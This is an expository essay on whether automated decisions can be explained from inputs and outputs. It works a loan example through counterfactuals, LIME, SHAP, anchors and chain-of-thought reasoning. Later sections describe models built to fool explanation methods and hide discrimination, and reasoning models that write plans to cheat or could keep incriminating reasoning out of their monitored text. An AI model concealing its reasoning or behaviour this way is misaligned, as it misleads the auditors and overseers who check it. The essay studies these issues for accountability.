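# Can automated decisions be explained without interpreting the model's internal computation?

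## What explaining an automated decision involves

An automated decision system is software that takes in data about a case and returns a decision, or a recommendation that a person then follows or overrides. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applications, and welfare offices to work out who qualifies for a benefit. The people affected often want to know the reasons for a decision. If a programmer wrote the system's rules, somebody can usually find the reasons by reading them, but a system that learned its behaviour from data may have no rules that a person could read. Researchers disagree about whether explaining such a system's decisions requires working out what happens inside it.

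It helps to have a case small enough to check by hand. A lender computes

score = income − 2 × debt

with both amounts in thousands of euros, and approves a loan when the score is 10 or more. An applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 12. Her score is 30 − 24 = 6, and the lender refuses.

### Written rules and trained models

Someone at the lender may have typed that formula in. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues call such systems hand-coded in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026). Their real-world examples are the platforms that American states use to decide who gets public benefits, such as Florida's ACCESS. When those platforms failed, it was typically because someone had coded a rule wrongly. Hand-coded systems can have thousands of interacting rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind.

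The lender could also have got its numbers from past loans. A training procedure starts by multiplying income and debt by arbitrary numbers, compares the resulting scores with who actually repaid, and adjusts the numbers until the fit stops improving. The adjusted numbers (here 1 and −2) are the weights of the trained model. A person can still read a model with two weights. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a similar but larger model, scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 for a county in Pennsylvania. It is a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum put through a fixed curve. Rystrøm and colleagues class it as a glass-box system because an auditor can look up which variables push the score upwards.

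They use "black-box" only for models whose learned logic even experts cannot understand. Amazon's abandoned CV-screening system, trained on ten years of CVs, marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, and no single rule contained the bias. Large language models are also black boxes, and an organisation using one has usually bought it from a supplier and cannot inspect how that supplier trained it.

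### Why nobody can read a neural network off its weights

Many of these opaque models are neural networks, which consist of small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer. In many designs, it does so only when the total is positive. The internal computation is all of these steps, from input to output. Anyone who has the model can print every number in this computation, but it is difficult to work out what the numbers mean.

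In the lender's formula, the −2 means that another thousand euros of debt lowers any applicant's score by two points. A unit inside a network could use the same weights but output income − 2 × debt − 10 only when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. For the refused applicant the sum is −4, so the unit outputs zero, and it still outputs zero if her debt falls to 11. For someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 15, the sum is 10, and each thousand euros of debt changes the output by two. The effect of the weight therefore depends on the applicant. Large models have billions of weights, and what each contributes depends on the outputs of other units for the same input.

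Training also doesn't make a network's units match human categories. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Single units often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. One suggested reason is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis and note that units with mixed meanings can arise even when a network has enough units to give each concept its own. A network may also represent things that humans have no name for.

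Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether another AI system could interpret a model's weights. Ahmed gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, with no tools and no way to run the networks. One classifier sorted photographs into ten classes, and Claude correctly found that its outputs split into two groups, which were the vehicles and the animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude found the groups in their new places but attached class names from the familiar order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. Claude also mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photos. Ahmed concludes that Claude was doing local arithmetic and filling in the meaning from well-known datasets.

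These were mostly single runs on one model, so they are limited evidence. Ahmed was following up a report by Takehi and colleagues that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, could tell from a small network's weights which game the network had learned to play. But Takehi and colleagues had stated in the prompt what each input channel represented.

### Query access, white-box access and interpretation

Arguments about explanation often fail to distinguish between being able to question a model, having access to its internals, and understanding those internals.

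Query access, or black-box access, means being able only to send inputs to a model and see its outputs. The applicant would have it if the lender let her fill in the form again with a different amount of debt. An outside regulator who arrives after something has gone wrong typically has only query access, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same is often true of outside evaluators of the most advanced models, though developers sometimes let them read the model's written reasoning as well. Query access is weak, but it produces evidence about the actual system in use, which is one reason *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an audit.

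White-box access means being able to read or use the model's weights, activations (the numbers that the units output for a particular input) and gradients. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, also include the ability to train the model further. "Grey-box" access falls between black-box and white-box access, but writers define it differently. Casper and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and records without any view of the weights. Casper and colleagues classify access to training data, source code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access.

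Interpreting a model's internals means explaining what its computation does in terms people can understand. For example, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how a language model trained to have nearly all its weights at zero closes a string in Python code, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. The model encodes which kind of mark opened the string, finds that mark again at the end and copies its type. The few connections that do this still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted those connections. OpenAI adds that its sparse models are much smaller than leading ones and that large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted.

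A method can have white-box access to a model without interpreting its computation. For example, a gradient gives, for each input, how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. For the lender's score, it is +1 for income and −2 for debt. For a neural network, a standard routine computes the gradient by working backwards from the output through the layers, using the weights, and it works even if no human understands the network. Developers use gradients to draw heat maps over photographs, marking the regions that influenced a classification. Grad-CAM, a well-known method of this kind, uses the network's internals without anyone having to interpret them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) groups Grad-CAM with methods that explain a decision by its sensitivity to the inputs. Barez and colleagues point out that such maps show which pixels matter but not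 how the network represents or uses them.

Someone with query access can sometimes get the same numbers by hand. Raising the applicant's debt from 12 to 13 lowers her score from 6 to 4, which gives the −2. This doesn't work if the lender returns only yes or no, because the applicant is refused at both debt levels. So even if white-box access improves an explanation, that doesn't show that anyone has to understand the network. Gradient-based attacks and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned, both need white-box access, but Casper and colleagues list them separately.

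A person can have full access to a model's internals and still not understand its decision. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that one could print all the weights and activations behind a decision. The printout would accurately record the process, but readers couldn't use it for any but the most trivial problems.

### Four purposes

Whether an explanation is any good depends on what somebody wants to do with it.

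The refused applicant may want to change her situation so that she gets the loan next time. The lender can tell her that it would have approved her with a debt of 10, since 30 − 20 = 10. She can then pay off two thousand euros and apply again. As long as the lender keeps its formula, she doesn't need to know anything else about it.

She may instead want to challenge the decision as wrong. Some legal systems give people a right to an explanation partly for this reason, but an explanation can be true and give her something to do without helping her challenge the refusal. Suppose the lender's file is mistaken and she really owes 9, so her correct score is 12 and she should have got the loan. If the lender tells her that a debt of 10 would have been enough, she will spot the error at once. But the lender could just as truthfully tell her that an income of 34 would have been enough, and then she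 would look for better-paid work with no hint that the debt figure was wrong.

A broker who sends clients to the lender wants to predict the next decision. If the broker hears that the lender would have approved this applicant with a debt of 10, the broker might send a client with an income of 25 and a debt of 10. That client scores 5, and the lender refuses. The applicant needed a decision-level explanation, an account of why one decision came out as it did, but the broker needs to know how the model behaves across many cases.

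A regulator may want to find out whether the lender is concealing something. The software might, for example, also subtract 20 points from anyone living in one postcode. If the applicant lives elsewhere, everything the lender has told her is still true, and no statement about her income and debt would reveal the extra rule. A regulator with query access could find it by varying the postcode, but only if someone thought to try that. Detecting concealment is the hardest of the four purposes for an outside account to serve, because the person asking does not know in advance what to ask.

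### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also sound right and be wrong. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds, while faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output. The American standards body NIST asks for something close to faithfulness, which it calls explanation accuracy. It says an accurate explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" (quoted in Casper et al.).

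Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she has not been with her employer long enough. She will probably believe this, because lenders do care about length of employment, but the formula does not include it. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation can also sound implausible. One image-recognition system, reported in 2017, had learned to recognise pictures of horses by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them, so the faithful explanation of why it called a picture a horse was the tag.

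Plausible explanations are easy to find because many different rules can fit the same decision. Sheh and Monteath compare the problem to drawing functions through a single data point, since infinitely many pass through it. The applicant's refusal fits a rule that income must be at least 35, a rule that debt must be at most 11, and a rule that income must be at least three times debt. The lender uses none of these. If the lender then approves someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 15, that decision contradicts the debt rule but fits the other two.

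How much harm an unfaithful explanation does again depends on its purpose. If the applicant believes the rule about three times the debt, she will try to get her debt down to 10, and at 10 the lender will approve her, even though the rule is wrong. But a broker who relies on the same rule will send in a client with an income of 15 and a debt of 5, who will score 5 and be rejected.

Sheh and Monteath make a similar distinction. They think a plausible answer can be good enough when a service robot surprises its user by going the long way round a building, but they want the true reason for forensic and compliance work. They also warn that someone who receives a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the decision, may be unable to tell it from an account of the actual process.

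### Four positions

People who have thought about this problem have come down in roughly four places.

1. Varying a model's inputs and watching its outputs gives people the reasons they need, for instance as a counterfactual explanation (the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision) or a feature attribution (numbers that divide responsibility for the output among the inputs).
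2. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, in a chain of thought, already supplies an account of itself, and people can use that account if they check it with care.
3. Organisations should record and prove which data reached a decision and what processing they went through, so that nobody has to take a story about the model on trust.
4. Someone has to work out what the model computes inside, because a model can give the right outputs on every case that anyone tries and still be getting them in a way that breaks down on the next one.

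Barez and colleagues stress that two models with the same input-output behaviour can carry out very different computations, and the last position rests on this fact. If the two models agreed on every possible input, the difference would hardly matter to an applicant or a broker. In the lender's case, one could check this, because incomes and debts in whole thousands from 0 to 200 give 40,401 combinations, and a computer can try them all in a moment. Nobody can try every text that someone might send to a language model. Barez and colleagues think that mechanistic analysis is most needed for uncovering intentions that a model's outputs hide and for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs, but they also call it resource-intensive and often incomplete.

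A person can hold one of these positions about loan decisions and another about language models that write software. The question is therefore more useful when it asks for which purposes an explanation from outside the model is enough, and under what conditions. The purposes are acting on a decision, challenging it, predicting the next one, and detecting concealment. The conditions are how simple the model is, what access the person asking has, and whether whoever supplies the explanation has a reason to mislead.

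## The case for explaining decisions from inputs and outputs

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) think an explanation should help the person affected by a decision understand the reasons for it, contest it if it was wrong, or change something to get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the system's internal logic.

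"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" gives the example of a lender that tells an applicant it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan at £45,000. This explanation describes how the decision depends on facts about her without describing how the model combined them. The EU's Court of Justice expressed a similar idea in a 2025 ruling.

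Wachter and colleagues also doubt that a description of the network's internal computation would help the applicant much. The largest networks already had more than ten million parameters when they wrote, and people can hold about seven items in working memory. But an interpretation doesn't have to list the parameters, and OpenAI's account of how its small model closes a Python string takes only a few sentences. Wachter and colleagues' main point still holds, because even a good account of the lender's network might not tell the applicant whether a pay rise of £5,000 would be enough. She could find that out by entering £35,000 in the form.

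### Saying what made the difference

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on. A good explanation lets people work out how the outcome would have changed if particular factors had been different. To find out whether a factor makes a difference, someone has to intervene on it, which means changing it without disturbing anything else that might affect the outcome by another route.

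Such interventions are often impossible; economists, for example, can't rerun last year with a different interest rate. But automated decisions are an unusually easy case for Woodward's theory, because anyone with query access to a lender's model can enter a higher income, keep the debt the same and see the new decision.

Wachter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different philosophical starting point. They draw on theories of knowledge and ask what explains a belief. Someone may believe a man is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn, and would stop believing it if they learned he was a Leo. His star sign explains the belief, even though it has no effect on whether he is trustworthy. In the same way, a fact about a loan applicant can explain a model's decision even if it has no bearing on whether she would repay.

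A single counterfactual explains little by Woodward's standard, because he expects a good explanation to answer many what-if questions and the £45,000 counterfactual answers only one. Wachter and colleagues also accept that a counterfactual can be a poor guide to the future, since someone who switches careers to earn more may change other facts the model uses. It would still be a true statement about the decision the lender has already made.

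### Finding the nearest change

Many changes would have got the applicant her loan, including winning ten million euros. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest one. Their algorithm searches for an altered version of her data, x′, that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data x′, and y′ is the output she wants. The squared term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and d measures how far the altered data are from her actual data. The weight λ sets how much the squared term counts, and the algorithm raises it step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

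Features come in different units, so the distance needs a common scale. They divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose the lender from the earlier example has had five applicants, with debts of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 20 thousand euros. The median debt is 10, the debts deviate from it by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 10, and the median deviation is 2. If the applicants' incomes are 20, 32, 40, 48 and 75, the same steps give a median deviation of 8.

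The refused applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 12, and her score of 6 is four points short. She could make up the difference by raising her income by 4, a distance of 4/8 = 0.5, or by cutting her debt by 2, a distance of 2/2 = 1.0. Combinations of the two fall between these distances, so the nearest counterfactual is an income of 34 with her debt unchanged.

If only her income changes, rising by a, the total is λ(4 − a)² + a/8. This is smallest when a = 4 − 1/(16λ), so a larger λ brings the best rise closer to 4. With λ at 0.1, the best rise is 3.375, which brings her score to 9.375, and the lender would still refuse her. With λ at 10, the best rise is 3.994, which rounds to the 4 she needs for approval.

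In their experiments, Wachter and colleagues ran this search with a standard gradient-based optimiser for training networks. Their version therefore uses white-box access, but nobody has to interpret the network. One can also find counterfactuals with query access alone, by trying many altered inputs.

They tested the algorithm on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the prediction to be exactly average. With a plain squared distance, and with race restricted to its two recorded values, the algorithm proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to about 4. Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grades added little to the plain distance. With MAD scaling,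 the algorithm left the grade averages unchanged and altered only exam scores and race.

Two of the five students were black, and for both of them the nearest counterfactual included being white, which was evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But the counterfactuals for the three white students did not mention race, although the same network had scored them. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Counterfactuals can confirm a suspicion that a model follows a concealed rule, but they cannot rule out such a rule.

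For loans too, the choice of distance affects which change counts as nearest, even when the model stays the same. If past debts had varied twice as much, with a deviation of 4, cutting the debt by 2 would be a distance of 0.5, the same as raising the income by 4. Raising the income by 2 and cutting the debt by 1 would also be a distance of 0.5, as would every other mixture that just reaches the threshold. If the lender measured both changes in thousands of euros instead, the debt cut would be nearest. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compare counterfactuals to the "principal reasons" that American lenders must give under credit law. Both kinds of explanation highlight some features and withhold others, and the paper calls such explanations "far more complex and subjective than they appear".

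This choice can hurt the applicant. With the deviations above, the nearest counterfactual concerns her income, so it would not help her notice an incorrect debt figure in the lender's file. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help here, but they leave the question of which set is sufficient to future research.

A list of altered pixels might be a correct nearest counterfactual for a photograph and still tell a person nothing useful, because a change too slight for people to see can make a network assign the picture to an entirely different class. Researchers who attack image classifiers look for such changes. Wachter and colleagues conclude that an altered input must be one that could occur in the world, and that counterfactuals for images will not be reliable until researchers can better describe what real images are like.

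### Fitting a simple model near the case

A counterfactual gives the applicant one target, but she might also want to know how much each fact counts for someone in her position. LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, estimates this with a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original. The procedure generates many altered versions of the case and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the real case, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

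For the lender's score, this gives +1 for income and −2 for debt, because the score is already linear. If the lender returns only yes or no, the result depends on how far the samples spread. If income and debt each change by at most one thousand euros, the best possible score is 31 − 22 = 9, so the lender refuses every sample and both coefficients are zero. With a wider spread, the lender approves some samples, and both features get some weight.

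Wachter and colleagues use a curve with a single input to show how a straight-line approximation can mislead. They fitted lines at the same point over different ranges, and some sloped upwards while others sloped downwards. They then imagined someone who wanted a score of −10 or lower. The line that matched the curve exactly around that point led to an input whose real score was 91.5, while a search for a counterfactual found an input that met the target.

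Simplified models are better suited to teaching trained professionals to predict what a complex system will decide and how it might fail. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter call them useful for this in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. The broker from the earlier example could use one to predict decisions for clients who resemble the refused applicant, provided the broker knows how similar they must be for the model to apply.

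### Dividing the result among the features

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, compares the applicant with a baseline, for example a typical applicant, and divides the difference between their outputs among the features. It takes its division rule from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who had worked out how to share a payoff among players who earned it together. One starts from the baseline, replaces its values with the applicant's one at a time, and notes how far the output moves when each feature changes. The feature's contribution is the average of these movements over all possible orders:

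φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

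The baseline is someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, whose score is 20. If income changes first, from 40 to 30, the score falls from 20 to 10. If debt changes first, the change in income lowers the score from 16 to 6. The fall is 10 in either order, so the contribution of income is −10. The change in debt lowers the score from 20 to 16 if it comes first and from 10 to 6 if it comes second, so the contribution of debt is −4. Together, the two contributions account for the full 14-point difference between the baseline and the applicant.

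Changing the baseline changes how the applicant's shortfall is divided between income and debt. For example, the baseline could be either of two people who would only just have got the loan. Compared with the one who has an income of 30 and a debt of 10, the applicant's whole shortfall comes from debt. Compared with the other, who has an income of 34 and a debt of 12, it all comes from income.

The attributions also depend on which output is explained. Suppose we explain the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and keep the original baseline of 40 and 10. The lender would still approve the baseline applicant after either change alone, and would refuse only after both. Each feature therefore gets −0.5, although income accounted for most of the fall in the score.

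SHAP also feeds the model inputs that could not describe real people. If a form asks for age and years in the current job, SHAP may combine a baseline age of 25 with an applicant's 30 years in the job. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

A dishonest lender can exploit this. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to build a model that detects artificial inputs and gives harmless outputs for them, while discriminating against some real applicants. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues rebuilt such models for loan approvals, with gender as the hidden feature, and for predicting reoffending, with race as the hidden feature. Across ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the hidden feature first in no more than 5% of explanations, with one exception. A regulator who suspects concealment should therefore be wary of these methods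 if the lender could have prepared for them.

### Finding a rule that keeps the decision in place

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed another method, anchors, in 2018. An anchor is a rule under which the output almost always stays the same, even when the other features change. The procedure builds a rule one condition at a time. It tests each candidate rule on sampled inputs that satisfy it, and accepts the rule only if a large enough share of them, say 95%, get the same output. Among the accepted rules, it selects the one that covers the most cases.

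If we hold the refused applicant's income at 30 and draw her debt from the five past applicants, the lender refuses in two cases out of five. It also refuses in two out of five if we hold her debt at 12 and draw her income from the past applicants. Neither her income nor her debt is an anchor by itself. But an income of at most 30 together with a debt of at least 12 guarantees a refusal, because nobody who fits that rule can score above 6.

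The rule is useful to the broker, who now knows not to send such clients, but less useful to the applicant. If her income rises to 31, she no longer fits the rule, but her score is 7 and the lender still refuses her. For a model with many features, the rule may need so many conditions that it covers hardly anyone else. The guarantee also depends on the samples. If all the past debts had been 11 or more, an income of 30 alone would have seemed to guarantee a refusal.

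### When the methods disagree

For the loan, debt is the more important feature by LIME's coefficients (−2, against +1 for income), but income is more important by SHAP's contributions (−10, against −4 for debt). The two methods also give income opposite signs. Both results are correct, and they differ even though the formula is known. LIME's coefficient for income is positive because more income raises any applicant's score, while SHAP's contribution is negative because this applicant's income is below the baseline.

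Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one knew that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it.

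Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. One is feature agreement, the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share. For the refused applicant, LIME and SHAP have a feature agreement of 0 when k is 1. When k is 2, it is 1 even though the order is reversed, because there are only two features. They compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

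The loan example suggests that some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods answer different questions. But an applicant who receives a single set of numbers can't tell which question was answered, and a lender can pick the method whose result it prefers. Other disagreements may be due to errors. Distinguishing these from the harmless ones requires knowing what the model relies on, and Krishna and colleagues point out that this is usually unknown for complex models in real use.

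In one later attempt to reduce the disagreement, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes consensus between explanations part of the training objective, so that a developer can control how much the methods disagree about a network. Less disagreement makes the explanations easier to use, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, still treat incompatible explanations as an open problem. They suggest that an organisation keep one rule-based surrogate for the whole life of a model, instead of producing a new explanation for every question. The surrogate must reproduce every decision on record, and the organisation must revise it whenever a new decision contradicts it.

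For example, if the lender refused a client with an income of 15 and a debt of 5, the rule that income must be at least three times debt would have to be dropped. Müller and colleagues do not claim that such a surrogate reveals the model's true reasoning, and they guarantee nothing about decisions not yet observed. They also assume that the model stays the same. This would give an auditor a consistent record to work from, but it would give no assurance to an applicant whose case is unlike any on record.

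### When a language model makes the decision

The lender's model takes two numbers, and a small change to either is easy to define. Some organisations now send a CV or a letter to a language model that another company runs. They can't compute the model's gradients, they pay for every altered input they test, and the smallest change to a letter is hard to define.

One simple approach is to remove one word at a time and see how much the model's confidence in its decision drops:

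importance of a word = P(decision | full text) − P(decision | text without that word)

A 200-word letter takes 201 queries. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, tested how stable such explanations are. They added typing errors, removed or reordered words, substituted synonyms, and translated texts into German and back, then checked whether the most important word changed.

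Across 64,800 comparisons on six models, the explanation changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, and in 12.5% for newer models from the Llama and Qwen families. The gap remained among cases where the decision stayed the same. But BERT and RoBERTa have about 110 and 125 million parameters, and the smallest of the newer models has 7 billion, so the difference may be due to size as much as design. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since a method that always picked the first word would be very stable on most of these tests without explaining any of the decisions.

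Removing words one at a time can fail to reveal the reason for a decision. Suppose a letter contains both "employed" and "salaried", and the model approves with probability 0.9 if it finds either word and 0.4 if it finds neither. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so each gets an importance of zero, even though together they raise the probability by 0.5. The Shapley formula would give each word 0.25. But a text of 200 words has 2²⁰⁰ subsets, so SHAP can only sample them, and the shortened texts it sends to the model are often not sentences anyone would write.

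Zhang and colleagues also needed the model's probability for each possible answer. If the interface returns only "suitable" or "unsuitable", removing a word will usually leave the answer unchanged, just as small changes to the applicant's income didn't change the lender's yes-or-no decision. Trying more alterations requires more queries to the model. According to Rawal and colleagues, explaining one prediction with the default settings takes 500 additional queries for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME.

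Rawal and colleagues, who include Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, dispense with altered inputs. Their method, Rule of Thumb, uses only decisions that the model has already made. It fits a formula that should predict the model's output as well as possible from whichever features one happens to know:

output ≈ F( G + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the known features j )

G is the starting guess for a case when nothing is known about it. Each fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much the guess should change on learning that feature j has the value xⱼ. For a yes-or-no decision, F converts the total into a probability. The fitting procedure hides features at random, so the formula must work with any subset of them. The feature that changes the guess most counts as the most important.

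This makes explanations fast once the fitting is done. For a model that predicted the outcomes of court appeals in India, the first explanation took 1,160 seconds on an ordinary processor, and each later one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP took about 1,320 seconds for each explanation.

Rawal and colleagues then checked whether the highlighted passages were the ones human annotators had marked as important, on a scale where chance is about 0.5 and a perfect match is 1. On the court cases, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. On film reviews that GPT-4.1-nano had classified through OpenAI's interface, Rule of Thumb scored 0.72. But they note that agreement with annotators doesn't make an explanation better. It is closer to a test of plausibility, because if a model decides for bad reasons, a faithful explanation should highlight different passages from those marked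 by people who know the good reasons.

Their results on concealment are more impressive. On models built to deceive LIME and SHAP, Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment. These models disguise their behavior when they detect artificial inputs, and Rule of Thumb never sends any. It can also test features that the model doesn't receive as separate inputs, as long as the auditor thinks of them and has data on them. In a CV-screening task with GPT-4.1-nano, Rawal and colleagues added each candidate's race, gender and political orientation to the analysis and found that they had negligible importance, in line with an earlier study of the same task.

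The method also helps when outsiders can't query the company's system. Rawal and colleagues repeated The Markup's audit of Amazon's product rankings, for which the news site had collected listings and trained its own model to imitate the rankings. When Rawal and colleagues trained other imitations with almost the same accuracy, SHAP gave different explanations for them, so Amazon could have dismissed any one result as a quirk of the imitation. Rule of Thumb works directly from the listings. Using it, they found that Amazon's own brands had an advantage, as SHAP had shown for The Markup's imitation. They also found that products sold by Amazon itself seemed to have an advantage.

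That second result shows a limitation of Rule of Thumb, which measures which facts help an observer predict the output. A fact can help with prediction without affecting the output. Suppose the lender's form asks whether applicants own a car, and the lender ignores the answer. People with higher incomes are more likely to own one, so car ownership helps predict the decision whenever income is hidden, and the method will give it some importance. Similarly, Amazon's ranking might depend on something that products sold by Amazon have in common, such as fast delivery, rather than on who sells them. By Woodward's standard, the method provides evidence of what correlates with the decision, and finding out what made the difference would take an intervention. A broker can still use the correlation to predict what the lender will do, but an applicant could not improve her chances by buying a car.

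## The case for relying on the model's own account

Many language models now produce a chain of thought, often pages of reasoning, before they give an answer. If a model assessing a loan application does this, and the text shows how it reached its decision, people can understand the decision by reading the text, without altering the application hundreds of times or decoding the model's activations.

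### Reasoning before the answer and justification after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes each token from all the text so far, including what it has just written. Suppose a bank gives a model the lender's formula and the refused applicant's figures. The model writes that twice the debt is 24, that 30 minus 24 is 6, that 6 is below 10, and then "refuse". The 6 was part of its input when it chose "refuse". Someone could change the 6 to 16, let the model continue, and see whether it now approves the loan. That would be an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it requires only the ability to edit the text.

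Suppose the model writes "refuse" first and the applicant then asks why. Whatever it writes next can't have caused the refusal. The justification may still be correct if the model repeats the same calculation to produce it. But a language model can write a convincing justification for almost any decision in its input, including one that somebody else put there.

Reasoning written before a decision is therefore more likely to be part of its cause than reasoning written afterwards. But the model's activations may have determined the refusal before it wrote a word, and the calculation may have had no effect.

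Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give another reason to take this text seriously. Companies train models to give answers that look helpful and harmless, and this training also shapes what an ordinary model writes when prompted to think aloud. Training for reasoning models instead rewards correct final answers and makes the reasoning that led to them more likely, usually without grading that reasoning. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would penalise in an answer, such as a plan to cheat.

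### Why hard tasks push reasoning into the text

Korbak and colleagues also argue that on sufficiently hard tasks a model can't reach the answer without using the text. Their argument depends on the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. The largest probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. For each token, computation passes through the layers once, from bottom to top. A layer can use what lower layers have computed, for this token or for earlier ones, but it can't send anything back down. This limits how many steps the model can do when each step needs the result of the one before.

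Take a credit line whose interest rate each month depends on whether the previous month's balance was above €10,000. A model has to work out the balance after 240 months, and we can suppose that each of its 100 layers handles one month. In a single pass, it gets no further than month 100. To continue, it has to write the balance down, because only written tokens get from the top of the network back to the bottom, where the next pass reads them. With the balance for month 100 in the text, the model can reach month 200. It writes that balance down too, and can then finish. For a task with T steps and a model with L layers:

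number of times the model must write down a result ≥ T/L − 1

Here the minimum is 240/100 − 1 = 1.4, so the model must write at least twice. The answer depends on both written balances, and anyone who has the text can read them.

The argument fails if the task has a shortcut. At a fixed interest rate, one formula gives the balance after any number of months, so the model might not need to write anything. A chain of thought can also help for reasons other than its content. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites experiments in which meaningless strings preserved much of the benefit on some tasks. Extra tokens give a model more room to compute things in parallel. But a meaningless string can't carry the balance for month 100 into the next pass, so these results don't undermine the argument for tasks that must be done step by step. Wang thinks reasoning mostly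 happens in a model's activations, but accepts that the text is part of it when a task requires explicit intermediate steps.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can by default understand what is in it. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The first claim follows from the architecture, while the second is an observation about current models, which learned language from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

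If the worst things an AI system could do require long planning, the plan should show up in its written reasoning. This makes the argument most relevant to detecting concealment. Models also often write down more than they need to. Korbak and colleagues report that misbehaving models have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. The researchers consider this tendency less reliable than a need to reason in writing, since future models might lose the habit.

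### Easy tasks and misleading text

Deciding the refused applicant's case takes one multiplication, one subtraction and one comparison. A large language model can do that without writing anything, so the necessity argument doesn't apply to this case. The same is probably true of many decisions that people want explained. A model can mark down a CV because of the candidate's sex without writing out a plan. The argument is therefore least helpful to someone who wants to challenge an ordinary refusal.

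On harder tasks, the chain of thought must contain something the answer depends on, but it need not contain everything. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it could hold only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating reasoning stays in the activations. They also say a model could in principle use words in a sense no reader could work out.

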